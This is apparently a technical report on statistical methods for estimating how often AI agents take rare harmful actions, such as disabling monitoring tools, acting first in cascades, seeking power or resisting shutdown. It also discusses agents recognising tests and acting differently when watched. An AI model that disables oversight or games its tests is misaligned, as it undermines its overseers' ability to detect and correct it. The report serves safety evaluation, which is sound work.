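| Correlation between agents | Chance of at least 1 low-threshold agent | At least 3 | At least 5 | At least 10 |
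|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 7.9% | 0.34% | less than 1 in 10 million |
| 0.01 | 50% | 12.5% | 3.1% | 0.08% |
| 0.1 | 21% | 10.5% | 6.8% | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.1% | 3.6% | 3.1% | 2.3% |

If a cascade needs five low-threshold agents, it is possible about 20 times as often with a correlation of 0.1 as with independent draws. Even a correlation of 0.01, which a tester could easily overlook, raises the chance ninefold. Most deployments have hardly any low-threshold agents, but about one in 40 has low thresholds in more than a tenth of its agents.

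If one instigator is enough to start a cascade, correlation lowers the risk. The low-threshold agents are concentrated in fewer deployments, so the chance of having at least one falls from 63 to 21 percent at a correlation of 0.1. Assuming independence is therefore cautious when r, the number of instigators required, is 1, but dangerous when r is large. Showing that r is 5 or 10 greatly reduces the number of tests needed only if the agents are nearly independent.

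No one has published a direct measurement of this correlation for low thresholds, but researchers have measured how often models make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models on questions with one right and one wrong answer. When copies of one model answered separately, their errors had an average correlation of 0.68. By the design-effect formula, ten copies provide about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters.

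Between different models, the correlation was 0.40, so ten agents are worth about 2.2 independent ones. Begin and colleagues also ran markets in which ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B placed bets. All ten were right, or all ten wrong, far more often than independent errors would produce, a pattern that a beta-binomial model describes. Going from five copies to 40 added almost nothing.

Training models to give answers that users prefer may contribute to this. Begin and colleagues compared versions of Tulu 3 8B before and after preference optimization, which trains a model on examples of better and worse answers. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80.

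These copies all received the same question, so they had more in common than agents working on different tasks would. The questions also came from a collection of popular misconceptions, which may have increased the correlation. The figure of 0.68 is therefore better read as a sign of what could happen when a whole deployment receives the same message than as an estimate for ordinary use.

Mixing models from several companies may help less than one would expect from the number of companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models make correlated errors, and that the correlation is stronger among models from the same company and among larger models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers or model families may overstate a system's diversity, and recommends measuring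 how the models behave.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports some of the highest published correlations between models' errors, 0.74 to 0.82 for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Each error is the difference between a forecast and what happened. When an event surprises everyone, all forecasters err in the same direction, so some correlation would appear even if the models reasoned quite differently.

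### What population the tests represent

The sampling frame is the set of contexts from which a tester draws, and a bound on p applies only to that set. If 1 percent of a deployment's contexts are of a kind the frame leaves out, p could be 1 percent or more after any number of clean tests. In a deployment of 10,000 agents, about 100 would be working in contexts that no test resembled.

A large number of tests can include very few from one group. Between 2007 and 2010, 21 EU countries and Norway tested more than 13,000 animals, mostly red deer and white-tailed deer, for chronic wasting disease, a fatal brain disease of deer, and found no cases. If these had been a random sample of all deer, the result would have implied a prevalence of at most about 1 in 4,300. But *Chronic wasting disease (CWD) in cervids* (Ricci, Allende and colleagues, 2017) reports that only 74 of the samples came from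 reindeer, and 74 negative tests are consistent with a prevalence of up to 4 percent among reindeer. Europe's first known case was found in 2016 in a wild reindeer in Norway.

In *Monitoring of chronic wasting disease (CWD) (IV)*, Koutsoumanis, Allende and colleagues (2023) analyzed a later, much larger survey that tested 155,660 animals in eight countries and found 31 cases in Norway, Sweden and Finland. They concluded that the other five countries still could not rule out the disease, because Norway had carried out 84 percent of the tests and coverage of areas and species was uneven elsewhere.

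The survey plan also gave priority to animals that seemed more likely to be infected, including those killed on roads. In moose and red deer, infection was more than ten times as common in the high-risk groups as in healthy hunted animals. But the results did not support including road kills, and Koutsoumanis and colleagues recommended removing them from the priority list. AI testers can also save many runs by concentrating on the contexts they find suspicious, as long as their suspicions are correct.

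When a language model writes the test contexts, the gap between testing and deployment is harder to see. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, sampled 100,000 queries from a single prompt to test whether models would explain how to make a dangerous substance. This method produces many queries efficiently, but they share the generating model's habits. A bound from such a set applies to the queries that this model tends to write, not to those that users will send. Jones and colleagues state that their forecasts assume the same distribution of queries in testing and deployment. They suggest that data from a trial release could narrow the difference, though such data cannot show how usage will change later.

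The hardest contexts to sample are those that occur only in a crisis. In a hypothetical deployment of 10,000 agents, 20 percent become low-threshold agents during a major outage, which happens on one day in 1,000, and none do on other days. The average p is 1 in 5,000, equivalent to two low-threshold agents at any time, but the actual number is zero on ordinary days and about 2,000 during an outage. A tester could complete 100,000 runs on an ordinary day without a positive result, yet the chance of at least one such outage within a year is about 31 percent.

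Ross, So and colleagues (2026) observed a reversal of this kind in a simulated stock market, described in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. Agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash traded alongside random traders. With mixed market commentary, every trade the language models made moved the price toward the asset's true value, and adding more of these agents made prices more accurate. Ross and colleagues then gave every agent commentary claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high. The share of trades in the right direction fell to 68 percent for Gemini, 54 percent for Haiku and 42 percent for Sonnet. When language models made up the whole market, pricing errors were five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders.

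The commentary also included a false instruction to trade on the lower value, so part of the effect came from agents obeying it. Each condition had only three simulations, but tests under neutral commentary would have led an operator to expect the opposite of what happened. Adding agents made the error larger because they all received the same false information.

A tester can treat crises as a separate population and calculate a separate bound on p for them. If 3,000 independent crisis contexts produce no positive result, p in such crises is at most about 1 in 1,000. The contexts have to cover many different emergencies, because 3,000 runs of one imagined outage would have the same clustering problem as repeated runs of any other context. Even then, the bound doesn't apply to kinds of emergency that nobody thought to include.

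Even well-chosen tasks can give unrepresentative results if the model recognizes that it is being tested. If agents recognize 90 percent of the tests and never act in those, 30,000 runs in which no agent acts give only as much evidence as 3,000, and the upper bound on p rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The tester usually doesn't know what share of the tests the agents recognize. The scenes needed to measure low thresholds, such as two agents out of 100 disabling a monitoring tool, may also look more artificial than ordinary work.

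Copying contexts from deployment records and changing only the other agents' reported actions would remove many of the clues that an agent is being tested. The tester can also compare how often agents do common, harmless things, such as asking for confirmation before deleting a file, in tests and in deployment. A clear difference would be evidence that the agents are responding to the test environment or that the contexts differ in some other way. Similar rates would be weaker evidence that agents behave the same way in both, since an agent that recognized a test might change only the rare behavior the tester was trying to find.

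## Importance sampling and multilevel splitting

In plain sampling, a tester runs agents exactly as the operator will deploy them and waits for one to act. Estimating p, the probability that an agent acts in a given run, with a relative standard error of 10 percent requires seeing 100 cases. If p is 1 in a million, that takes about 100 million runs, or 190 years on a single machine at a minute per run.

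In nearly all ordinary test runs, the agent would just do its job. Importance sampling and multilevel splitting both make the rare event happen more often during testing, then correct the estimate of its probability to account for this.

### Changing the odds and correcting for it

Importance sampling draws samples from a proposal distribution in which the rare event is common. For a language model, the proposal is often an altered copy of the model that is more likely to misbehave.

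Let x stand for everything that happens in one run. The original model produces x with probability P(x), and the proposal produces it with probability Q(x). Let h(x) be 1 if the run contains the event and 0 if it does not. The probability of the event is the sum of P(x)h(x) over all possible runs. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

p = Σ P(x) h(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x) / Q(x)] × h(x).

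The right-hand side is an average over runs drawn from the proposal. A tester can therefore draw n runs from the proposal and estimate p as

(1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) h(xᵢ), where w(x) = P(x) / Q(x).

The ratio w(x) is the run's importance weight, which is unrelated to the model weights that determine how a model behaves. If the proposal makes a run 1,000 times more likely, that run counts as a thousandth of a case. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every run in which the original model would cause the event.

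For example, suppose an agent that sees nobody else acting has two ways to disable a monitoring tool. The table gives the probability of each outcome under the original model and under two proposals.

| What the agent does | Original model | Even proposal | Importance weight | Lopsided proposal | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on working | 99.99% | 50% | not needed | 50% | not needed |
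| Issues a stop command | 0.008% | 40% | 0.0002 | 0.1% | 0.08 |
| Edits the tool's settings | 0.002% | 10% | 0.0002 | 49.9% | 0.00004 |

The original agent disables the tool in 1 run out of 10,000. Under the even proposal it does so in half of all runs, and each of these cases has a weight of 0.0002. If 50 of 100 runs are cases, the estimate is 50 × 0.0002 / 100, which equals the true rate of 0.0001. The relative standard error is 10 percent. Plain sampling would need a million runs to reach the same error.

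### When the proposal misses a route

The lopsided proposal also disables the tool in half of its runs, but it almost never issues the stop command that accounts for 80 percent of the real cases. In about 90 percent of batches of 100 runs, the stop command never appears, and the estimate is about 0.00002, a fifth of the true figure. In most of the other batches the command appears once, and that single run raises the estimate to about eight times the true figure. The average over many batches is correct, but a tester normally has only one batch.

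Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two reasons why an estimate can be imprecise. The square of the relative standard error is

(1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r],

where r is the share of the proposal's runs that contain the event. The quantity χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the mix of routes among the proposal's cases differs from the mix among the original model's. Since r is 50 percent for both proposals, the first term is 1 for both. But χ² is zero for the even proposal and about 319 for the lopsided one, which would need about 64,000 runs to reach a relative standard error of 10 percent.

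A common check is the effective sample size, calculated here from the cases as (Σw)² / Σw². Fifty cases with equal weights have an effective sample size of 50. If the stop command turns up once in a lopsided batch, its weight is so much larger than the others that the effective sample size falls to about 1, which is a clear warning. But in the 90 percent of batches without a stop command, all the weights are equal and the effective sample size is about 50, so the check gives no warning that the estimate is much too low. Yang and colleagues caution that the observed weights cannot show that a proposal covers routes nobody has seen.

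The ideal proposal would produce only cases, in the same relative proportions as the original model. Every importance weight would then equal p, so a single run would give p exactly. But constructing this proposal requires already knowing p, so practical methods try to approximate it.

### Reaching a rare event in steps

Multilevel splitting leaves the model alone and breaks the event into stages. If every case has to pass through levels 1, 2 and so on up to K, then

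p = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × ... × P(level K, given level K − 1),

where level K is the event itself.

Suppose p is 1 in a million and there are six levels, with a tenth of the runs at each level reaching the next. A tester starts 5,400 runs, and about 540 reach level 1. The tester saves their states, copies them at random until there are 5,400 again, and lets each copy continue with fresh randomness. After six stages, the product of the six observed shares estimates p with a relative standard error of about 10 percent. This takes 32,400 partial runs instead of 100 million complete ones.

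These figures assume that the copies soon behave independently. Copies of the same state share a history, so the real saving would be smaller. The tester must also be able to save and restore the agent's files and tools along with its conversation.

For an agent that might disable a monitoring tool, the levels could be checking the tool's status, finding out how to stop it and writing the command. If half of the agents that disable the tool do so with a single command, without preparation, a tester who follows only the agents that pass through each level will estimate half the true probability. For a whole group, the levels could be the number of agents acting.

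Good levels can also be hard to find. Yang and colleagues point out that the perfect measure of progress would be the probability, at each point in a run, that the event will happen. At the start of the run, that probability is p, so calculating it is as hard as the original problem.

### Rare inputs to a fixed model

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, designed a test of such methods that later researchers have reused. They fed random strings of tokens to small transformers with one, two or four layers. The strings were drawn from eight distributions, such as hexadecimal characters, English words and fragments of Python code. The models always chose the most likely next token, so all the randomness came from the input. The rare event was the model choosing one particular token.

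To find the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs for each distribution and model. They kept target tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They then gave each estimation method about 65,500 model calls, so few that plain sampling was unlikely to produce a given target token even once.

One of Wu and Hilton's importance-sampling methods treated each position in the input separately and raised the probability of tokens that pushed the model toward the target output. Another replaced one token at a time, favoring inputs on which the target output scored highly. The first method worked better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones. They think this is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

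Both methods did better than an approach that splits the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) into two uncorrelated parts, then recombines parts from different inputs. This turns n real samples into n² artificial ones, some of which may produce the event, without any search for an input that triggers it.

Wu and Hilton still see promise in methods of this kind, because a search can fail even when the probability is easy to work out. They imagine a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is a scrambled code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but treating the codes as random immediately gives that code's probability.

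*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same models and inputs and found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest targets, because it never found a triggering input. Wu and Hilton had dealt with zeros by using the true probabilities to fit a correction to each method's estimates. This is reasonable for comparing methods on a benchmark, but a tester who doesn't know p can't do it.

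Parulekar and Liu applied multilevel splitting to the model's activations instead of its inputs. Each level is set by how far the target token's score is below that of the best alternative. At each level, the method discards the activations with the largest gaps, copies the others and shifts the copies slightly. It continues until the target token has the highest score.

When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, splitting beat every other method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombination on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, recombination did better than splitting because recombination tends to overestimate. An operator deciding whether agents are safe to deploy might prefer overestimates, although large enough ones would make every model look unsafe.

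Unlike importance sampling over inputs, the splitting method may find activations that no text can produce, because it draws them from a distribution fitted to real activations. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe its results as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds. Their comparison is least certain for the rarest targets. At a probability of 1 in a billion, the reference figure is based on about four cases in 4.3 billion inputs and has a relative standard error of about 48 percent.

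### Rare outputs from a fixed prompt

Angell and colleagues estimated how often a model would answer a fixed request harmfully. They made their proposal distribution with activation steering, which changes a model's behavior by adding a particular pattern to its activations or removing one.

Angell and colleagues found the pattern by comparing a model's average activations on 128 harmful requests with those on 128 harmless ones. The difference gave a direction associated with refusing, and partly removing it made the model refuse less. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but they resemble the original model's answers less, so the importance weights vary more. They used a tenth of their requests to choose the strength. They also let the proposal blend the original and steered models' probabilities at each token, or switch to the original model after the first few tokens.

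They tested the method on the same requests and models as in their repeated-sampling experiment. Estimates from 1,000 steered answers generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary ones. They report that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall. They could estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 steered answers. At that probability, 500 ordinary answers would contain no harmful one about 95 percent of the time.

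They also estimated how often two models would flatter the user or invent facts when asked ordinary but leading questions. The advantage over plain sampling was greater for flattery, the rarer of the two behaviors.

The results are weaker evidence for the lowest probabilities, providing only a loose check at 1 in 10,000 and hardly any below that. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, a reference sample of 10,000 answers contains only one harmful answer on average. Angell and colleagues also excluded from the comparison any request with no harmful answers in the reference sample.

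They also used the method to study rewording. For each of 309 requests, xAI's Grok-3 wrote 25 versions that were not designed to get around the models' safeguards. The table shows the estimates for one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes.

| Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | about 1 in a million | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 1 in 8 million | 28% |
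| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 in 5,000 | 45% |

The two lowest estimates are far too small to check with 10,000 samples. The high ones are more reliable, because plain sampling of the most harmful rewordings gave results in line with them. For a tester measuring thresholds, even a perfect estimate for one wording could be a very poor guide to how the agent will behave under another wording of the task.

### Training a proposal

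Steering requires examples of the behavior or of something closely related to it, and choosing the steering strength also requires some actual cases. If the event is extremely rare, finding these cases may be the main difficulty.

Yang and colleagues developed Iterative Unalignment to avoid this. It trains a copy of the model using a signal that rises as the copy becomes more likely to cause the event. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original. The method adjusts the penalty's strength automatically, increasing it if the importance weights become too uneven.

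The training signal doesn't have to match the event exactly. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that obtains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. A signal that rewards any such command would also encourage attempts without the permissions. Those attempts waste runs but don't bias the estimate, since the tester counts only runs in which the event actually happens. Leaving out some of the ways the event can happen is more serious, because the proposal may then rarely produce them and the estimate will usually be too low.

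The tests covered 319 events with GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a version of Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). In most cases, the event was that a chosen token appeared somewhere in a passage of 10 to 50 tokens. The tests used events like this because an accurate reference figure can be calculated from the model's next-token probabilities, even for events as rare as 1 in a billion.

For 50-token passages from GPT-2 Small and events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, importance sampling needed about 1,100 runs to get 95 percent of estimates within a factor of ten. Plain sampling needed about 92 million. Even counting the training of a proposal for each event, importance sampling was on average more than 800 times as efficient.

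The gain in efficiency depends heavily on how rare the event is. The next table covers events in which GPT-2 Small produces three particular tokens in a set order within a ten-token passage. As before, 95 percent of estimates must fall within a factor of ten of the true probability. A figure below 1 in the last column means that plain sampling was more efficient once training was included.

| Probability of the event | Plain runs needed | Runs from the trained proposal | Overall saving |
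|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 386 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 times |
| 1 in 9,700 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.42 times |
| 1 in 33,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 times |
| 1 in 174,000 | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6 times |
| 1 in 800,000 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 times |

When the probability was about 1 in 10,000, training a proposal took more work than it saved. A tester who needed to estimate p at that level in a single context might do better with plain sampling.

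When the three tokens could appear in any order, the proposal had to cover six orders instead of one, and the largest overall saving was only a factor of 11. An AI agent may have many more than six ways to disable a monitoring tool, and its tester may not be able to list them all.

### Searching with completions alone

Methods that steer or retrain a model require access to its internals, which an operator renting a model through an online service usually lacks. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that needs only the text a model produces and a score for each piece of text.

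One method, adapted from simulations of molecules, takes a completion, cuts it at some point, and has the model write a new ending. A rule then accepts or rejects the new version, favoring more extreme scores. Repeating this many times produces a collection of unusual texts. Because the tester knows exactly how strongly the rule favored each score, they can combine samples collected with the rule at several strengths and recover the original probabilities.

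Dorman and colleagues tried this on TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, with one prompt and completions of up to 100 tokens. They estimated how often it would write text that was very hard to read, and how often its completions would be unusually probable or improbable. With about 400 million generated tokens, roughly the same number as for plain sampling, they could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than plain sampling could. When they doubled the number of steps, some of the estimates in the tails changed by nearly 100%, so they consider those reliable only to the order of magnitude.

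The difficulty for threshold tests is finding a suitable score. A readability score changes gradually, so it shows whether a new ending is an improvement. Whether an agent disabled a tool is a yes-or-no outcome, so every run without that event gets the same score. Dorman and colleagues suggest building a smooth substitute that is closely related to the event. When Yang and colleagues ran this method on their own token events, it found no cases with a probability below about 1 in 100,000. They were comparing it with a method they had developed, so an independent comparison would be useful.

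### Why long runs are difficult

A language model writes one token at a time, so the importance weight of a run is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens. Small differences between the two models accumulate as the run gets longer.

Suppose the original model and the proposal usually differ by about 5 percent in the probability they assign to each token, and that the logarithms of the ratios are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. Then 10,000 runs of 50 tokens would have an effective sample size of about 8,800, counting all runs and not just cases. With 2,000 tokens per run, it would be about 67. With 20,000 tokens, which is not unusual for an agent on a long task, one or two runs would usually account for almost the entire estimate.

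Yang and colleagues found that the saving declined only moderately over the lengths they tried. For events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the overall saving fell from about 1,750 times with 10 tokens to about 950 times with 50. These results are weak evidence about runs hundreds of times longer.

Handing control back to the original model, as Angell and colleagues did, limits the problem because every later ratio is exactly 1. This works best when the first few tokens largely determine the outcome. But an agent might work normally for an hour and make the crucial decision near the end. A tester who knows where that decision occurs could let the original model run up to it and use the proposal only there.

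Conversations with other agents add no further ratios to the importance weight as long as those agents would respond identically to the same messages. Angell and colleagues used this to extend the formula to conversations, but did not test the extension. They also extended the formula to models that reason before answering. The importance weight must then cover the reasoning as well as the answer, so a tester who sees only a summary of the reasoning cannot calculate it.

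### Which kind of sampling the tail probability needs

None of these five studies measured the thresholds of AI agents. To adapt their methods, a tester would define the rare event as the agent acting at near-zero exposure.

Steering, training a proposal and rewriting completions can help estimate the join probability at that exposure in one context. They don't measure how that probability varies between contexts, and p is an average over all contexts. Wu and Hilton's methods and Parulekar and Liu's do vary the input, but they assume the model always responds to a given input in the same way. To estimate p, a tester has to sample contexts and also account for randomness in the model's responses within each one.

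How much importance sampling within contexts helps depends on how the risk is distributed across contexts. Suppose a tester can do 100,000 runs and p is 1 in 10,000. With plain sampling, the tester could use a different context for each run. Alternatively, the tester could choose 1,000 contexts and draw 100 runs in each from an excellent proposal distribution, which would measure every join probability to within about 10 percent. The table gives the relative standard error of the estimate of p for three populations.

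| How the risk is distributed | Plain sampling, 100,000 contexts | Importance sampling, 1,000 contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Every context has a join probability of 1 in 10,000 | 32% | under 1% |
| 1 context in 100 has a join probability of 1% | 32% | 32% |
| 1 context in 5,000 has a join probability of 50% | 32% | 224% |

In the last row, the 1,000 contexts will include no dangerous one about 82 percent of the time, and in those cases even a perfect proposal will find no risk. The repeated-sampling results from Angell and colleagues suggest that many contexts may carry a small risk, which would favor importance sampling. But their rewording results suggest that a few contexts may be far riskier than the rest, which would favor plain sampling across as many contexts as possible.

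### Choosing riskier contexts

Importance sampling can also change which contexts the tester draws. Suppose 1 percent of an operator's past contexts come from system outages, and the tester suspects that agents are more likely to act first during an outage. The tester could run 15,000 tests on outage contexts and 15,000 on all other contexts. Each outage context would have an importance weight of 0.02 (1 percent divided by 50 percent), and every other context would have a weight of 1.98.

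If agents act first in 1 percent of outage contexts and never in other contexts, p is 1 in 10,000. A sample of 30,000 contexts drawn in their natural proportions would contain about three cases, giving a relative standard error of 58 percent. The altered sample would contain about 150 cases, reducing the error to 8 percent.

This works only if the tester knows how common outages will be in deployment. If they are three times as common as in the records, the estimate will be a third of the true figure, no matter how many tests the tester runs.

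If none of the 30,000 tests produces a case, the altered sample gives a weaker guarantee than the natural one. Natural proportions would give the usual bound of 1 in 10,000. With the altered sample, all the remaining risk could be outside outages, where there were only 15,000 tests, and the bound is about 1 in 5,000. In general, after n clean tests from a proposal, the 95 percent bound on p is approximately

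3 × w_max / n,

where w_max is the largest importance weight that any case could have, including cases nobody has seen.

For an altered language model, w_max could be enormous. A tester can limit it by using the original model for a randomly chosen half of the runs and calculating the weights for the combined sample. No weight can then exceed 2, so the bound is at most 6/n, the same as the original model's half of the runs would give alone. Importance sampling can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate p if cases turn up, but it helps much less if the tester hopes to report that there were none.

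### Using exposure as the lever

Testers can use threshold tests to build a proposal without steering or training a model, because these tests already include a setting that makes agents more likely to act. Suppose an agent disables a monitoring tool in 40 percent of runs when 50 of the 99 others have done so, but in only 1 run in 100,000 when nobody has. The tester could run the agent with 50 others acting, then calculate the probability that the same model would have written the same text with nobody acting. Dividing this probability by the text's probability with 50 others acting gives the importance weight. This method requires the model's token probabilities, but no examples of agents acting alone.

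However, an agent may have different reasons for following a crowd than for acting first. When it sees 50 others disable the tool, it may often write that it is doing so because everyone else has. It would almost never write this when alone, so these runs would have tiny weights and add almost nothing to the estimate. An agent acting alone might disable the tool because the tool is slowing down its task. If this reason rarely comes up in a crowd, the estimate will usually be much too low, as it was with the lopsided proposal. Showing the agent two or five others instead of 50 would bring its reasons closer to those of an agent acting alone, but would also produce fewer cases of it disabling the tool.

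Exposure could also supply the levels for multilevel splitting over contexts. Suppose 20 percent of contexts lead an agent to act when 50 others are acting, 10 percent of those also do so at 25, 10 percent of those at 10, and 5 percent of those at 2. Multiplying the four shares gives a tail probability of 1 in 10,000, although no single step is rarer than 1 in 20. At each level, the tester would create variations of the surviving contexts and keep those in which the agent still acts. The variations would have to appear in the same proportions as in the deployment, or the search would favor contexts that are dangerous but unrealistic. The tester would also need several runs per context.

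This approach assumes that an agent willing to act alongside two others would also act alongside 50. YS's experiments give some reason to doubt this, because a claim that 80 percent of the group agreed with a dissenter sometimes set off fewer cascades than the dissenter speaking alone. An agent might also disable a tool if nobody else had dealt with the problem yet, but not if 50 others had already acted. The first level would eliminate that agent's context, even though the agent is an instigator.

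## Extrapolating from the most extreme contexts observed

A tester can measure how close each ordinary context comes to producing a rare event, then use the closest ones to forecast the worst context in a much larger deployment. This doesn't require making the event more common. Hydrologists use a similar method to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

### The distribution of a maximum

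Let G(x) be the probability that one measurement is at most x. The probability that the highest of n independent measurements is at most x is then G(x)^n, because all n must be at most x. This formula is exact but hard to use, because it magnifies small errors in G. If G(x) is 0.9999, the highest of 10,000 measurements is at most x about 37 percent of the time. If G(x) is 0.999, this happens about once in 22,000 attempts. A few hundred measurements are too few to distinguish these two values of G(x).

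Extreme value theory gets around this by using properties that maxima share. As n grows, the distribution of the maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, can settle into only three shapes. The Gumbel shape arises when the tail falls off roughly exponentially, and the maximum then rises by about the same amount each time the sample grows tenfold. Heavier tails lead to the Fréchet shape, and each tenfold increase in the sample then multiplies the maximum by about the same factor. The Weibull shape applies to some quantities with a fixed upper limit, which the maximum slowly approaches.

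A related result describes all the values beyond a high cut-off, not just the largest. The probability that such a value exceeds the cut-off by more than y is approximately

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. The tail is heavy if ξ is positive and has an upper limit if ξ is negative. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), an exponential tail. The tester has to choose the cut-off. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that a low cut-off leaves more values to fit, but that the formula may not describe them well.

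### Forecasting the worst query

Jones and colleagues applied this theory to language models. Their method starts with a query's elicitation probability, the probability that the model responds to it with a given behavior. Two queries that the model refuses in every test may have elicitation probabilities as different as 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a billion, and that difference provides information about the tail.

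They convert each probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. A probability of 1 in a million has a score of −2.63, 1 percent has −1.53, and 50 percent has 0.37. The score has no upper or lower limit, so a straight line through the scores can never forecast a probability above 100 percent.

Next, they take the ten highest scores from m test queries and estimate how rare each one is. The highest has a rarity of about 1 in m, the second highest 2 in m, and so on. If S(ψ) is the share of queries scoring above ψ, a Gumbel-type tail implies that

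log S(ψ) = aψ + b

for high scores. They fit a and b by least squares and extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries in deployment. This gives a forecast score of −(log n + b)/a, which they convert back into a probability.

The theory does not guarantee that these scores have a Gumbel-type tail. Jones and colleagues motivate this assumption by analogy with scaling laws in training, where the logarithm of a model's error changes steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used. The main support for the assumption is how well the forecasts performed.

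### How accurate the forecasts were

One set of experiments covered requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Sampling many answers to every query would have taken a lot of compute, so Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a key word within it. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000, on two Claude models from 2024 and their base models.

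The table compares the paper's method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Each error is an average over many forecasts.

| Quantity forecast | Error using the ten highest scores | Error using a bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the harmful sentence | factor of about 50 | factor of about 230 |
| Share of queries that make the key word likely | factor of about 6 | factor of about 4,500 |
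| Chance that at least one answer is the harmful sentence | factor of about 19 | factor of about 330 |

Forecasts extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000 fell within a factor of ten of the truth 86 percent of the time. With 1,000 queries, the average error at that scale was still a factor of about 16, so the misses must have been large. The method underestimated the worst query in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the bell-curve method.

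A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled real answers and checked them for the key word. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. Assuming that the worst query had already appeared would have been off by a factor of about 3.

The experiment closest to threshold testing varied the context instead of the request. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Under each prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose between two actions, one of which involved seeking power, resisting shutdown or moving its own weights elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. A developer most needs a forecast when no tested prompt has made the bad choice more likely than not. In those cases, the error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the bell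 curve.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a forecast based on ten scores is sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test. They give no margin of error, and they checked forecasts only up to about 1,000 times the test size. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what it does in open-ended work.

### A worked example with invented data

For agents, a context replaces a query, and the join probability at near-zero exposure replaces the elicitation probability. The tester must measure the join probability accurately in the highest-ranking contexts. Suppose 1,000 contexts each have a join probability of 1 in 10,000, and the tester runs each context 100 times. About ten contexts will produce one case by chance and appear to have a join probability of 1 percent, so the tester would be fitting the tail entirely to noise.

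Jones and colleagues suggest dropping queries early if they are unlikely to rank among the highest, which would leave more runs for the rest. Better estimates for each context would also help. Angell and colleagues used their importance-sampling results in a similar forecast, though only for a set of unseen queries about twice as large.

The following figures are invented. A tester accurately measures join probabilities in 1,000 contexts with nobody else acting. The ten highest are 3.0, 1.5, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.45, 0.4, 0.35, 0.3 and 0.28 percent, and the next ten fall from 0.25 to 0.15 percent. Fitting a line to the top ten scores gives

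ψ = −2.83 + 0.225 × log n.

For a deployment of 100,000 contexts, the forecast ψ is −0.24, or a join probability of 28 percent. The tester has never seen a context with a join probability above 3 percent. The next table shows how the forecast changes with the cut-off.

| Contexts used in the fit | Worst of 10,000 | Worst of 100,000 | Worst of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 highest | 14% | 34% | 55% |
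| 10 highest | 12% | 28% | 47% |
| 20 highest | 10% | 23% | 39% |

The rows agree fairly well, but they share the same few top values, so their agreement is little evidence of how much the forecast depends on which test cases happened to be sampled. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, calculated the error from random sampling when the tail is exactly straight. For a forecast from 44 test cases to 891, the error has a standard deviation of about three times the slope of the line. With the slope of 0.225 here, one standard deviation either side of 28 percent gives a range of about 8 to 53 percent. The example extrapolates a hundredfold instead of twentyfold, so its true range would be wider.

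They also found that the method tends to forecast too high when the tail is straight, which may help explain why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates. The usual ranking formula treats the top scores as slightly more common than they typically are, which makes the line rise too fast. Correcting for this would lower the forecast from 28 percent to about 19 percent.

An error in the assumed shape, ξ, could matter even more. When the tester fits k values, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k, or about 0.32 for ten values when ξ is near zero. With the same cut-off and scale as in the ten-context fit, changing ξ from −0.3 to 0.3 would raise the estimate for the worst of 100,000 contexts from about 4 percent to 97 percent.

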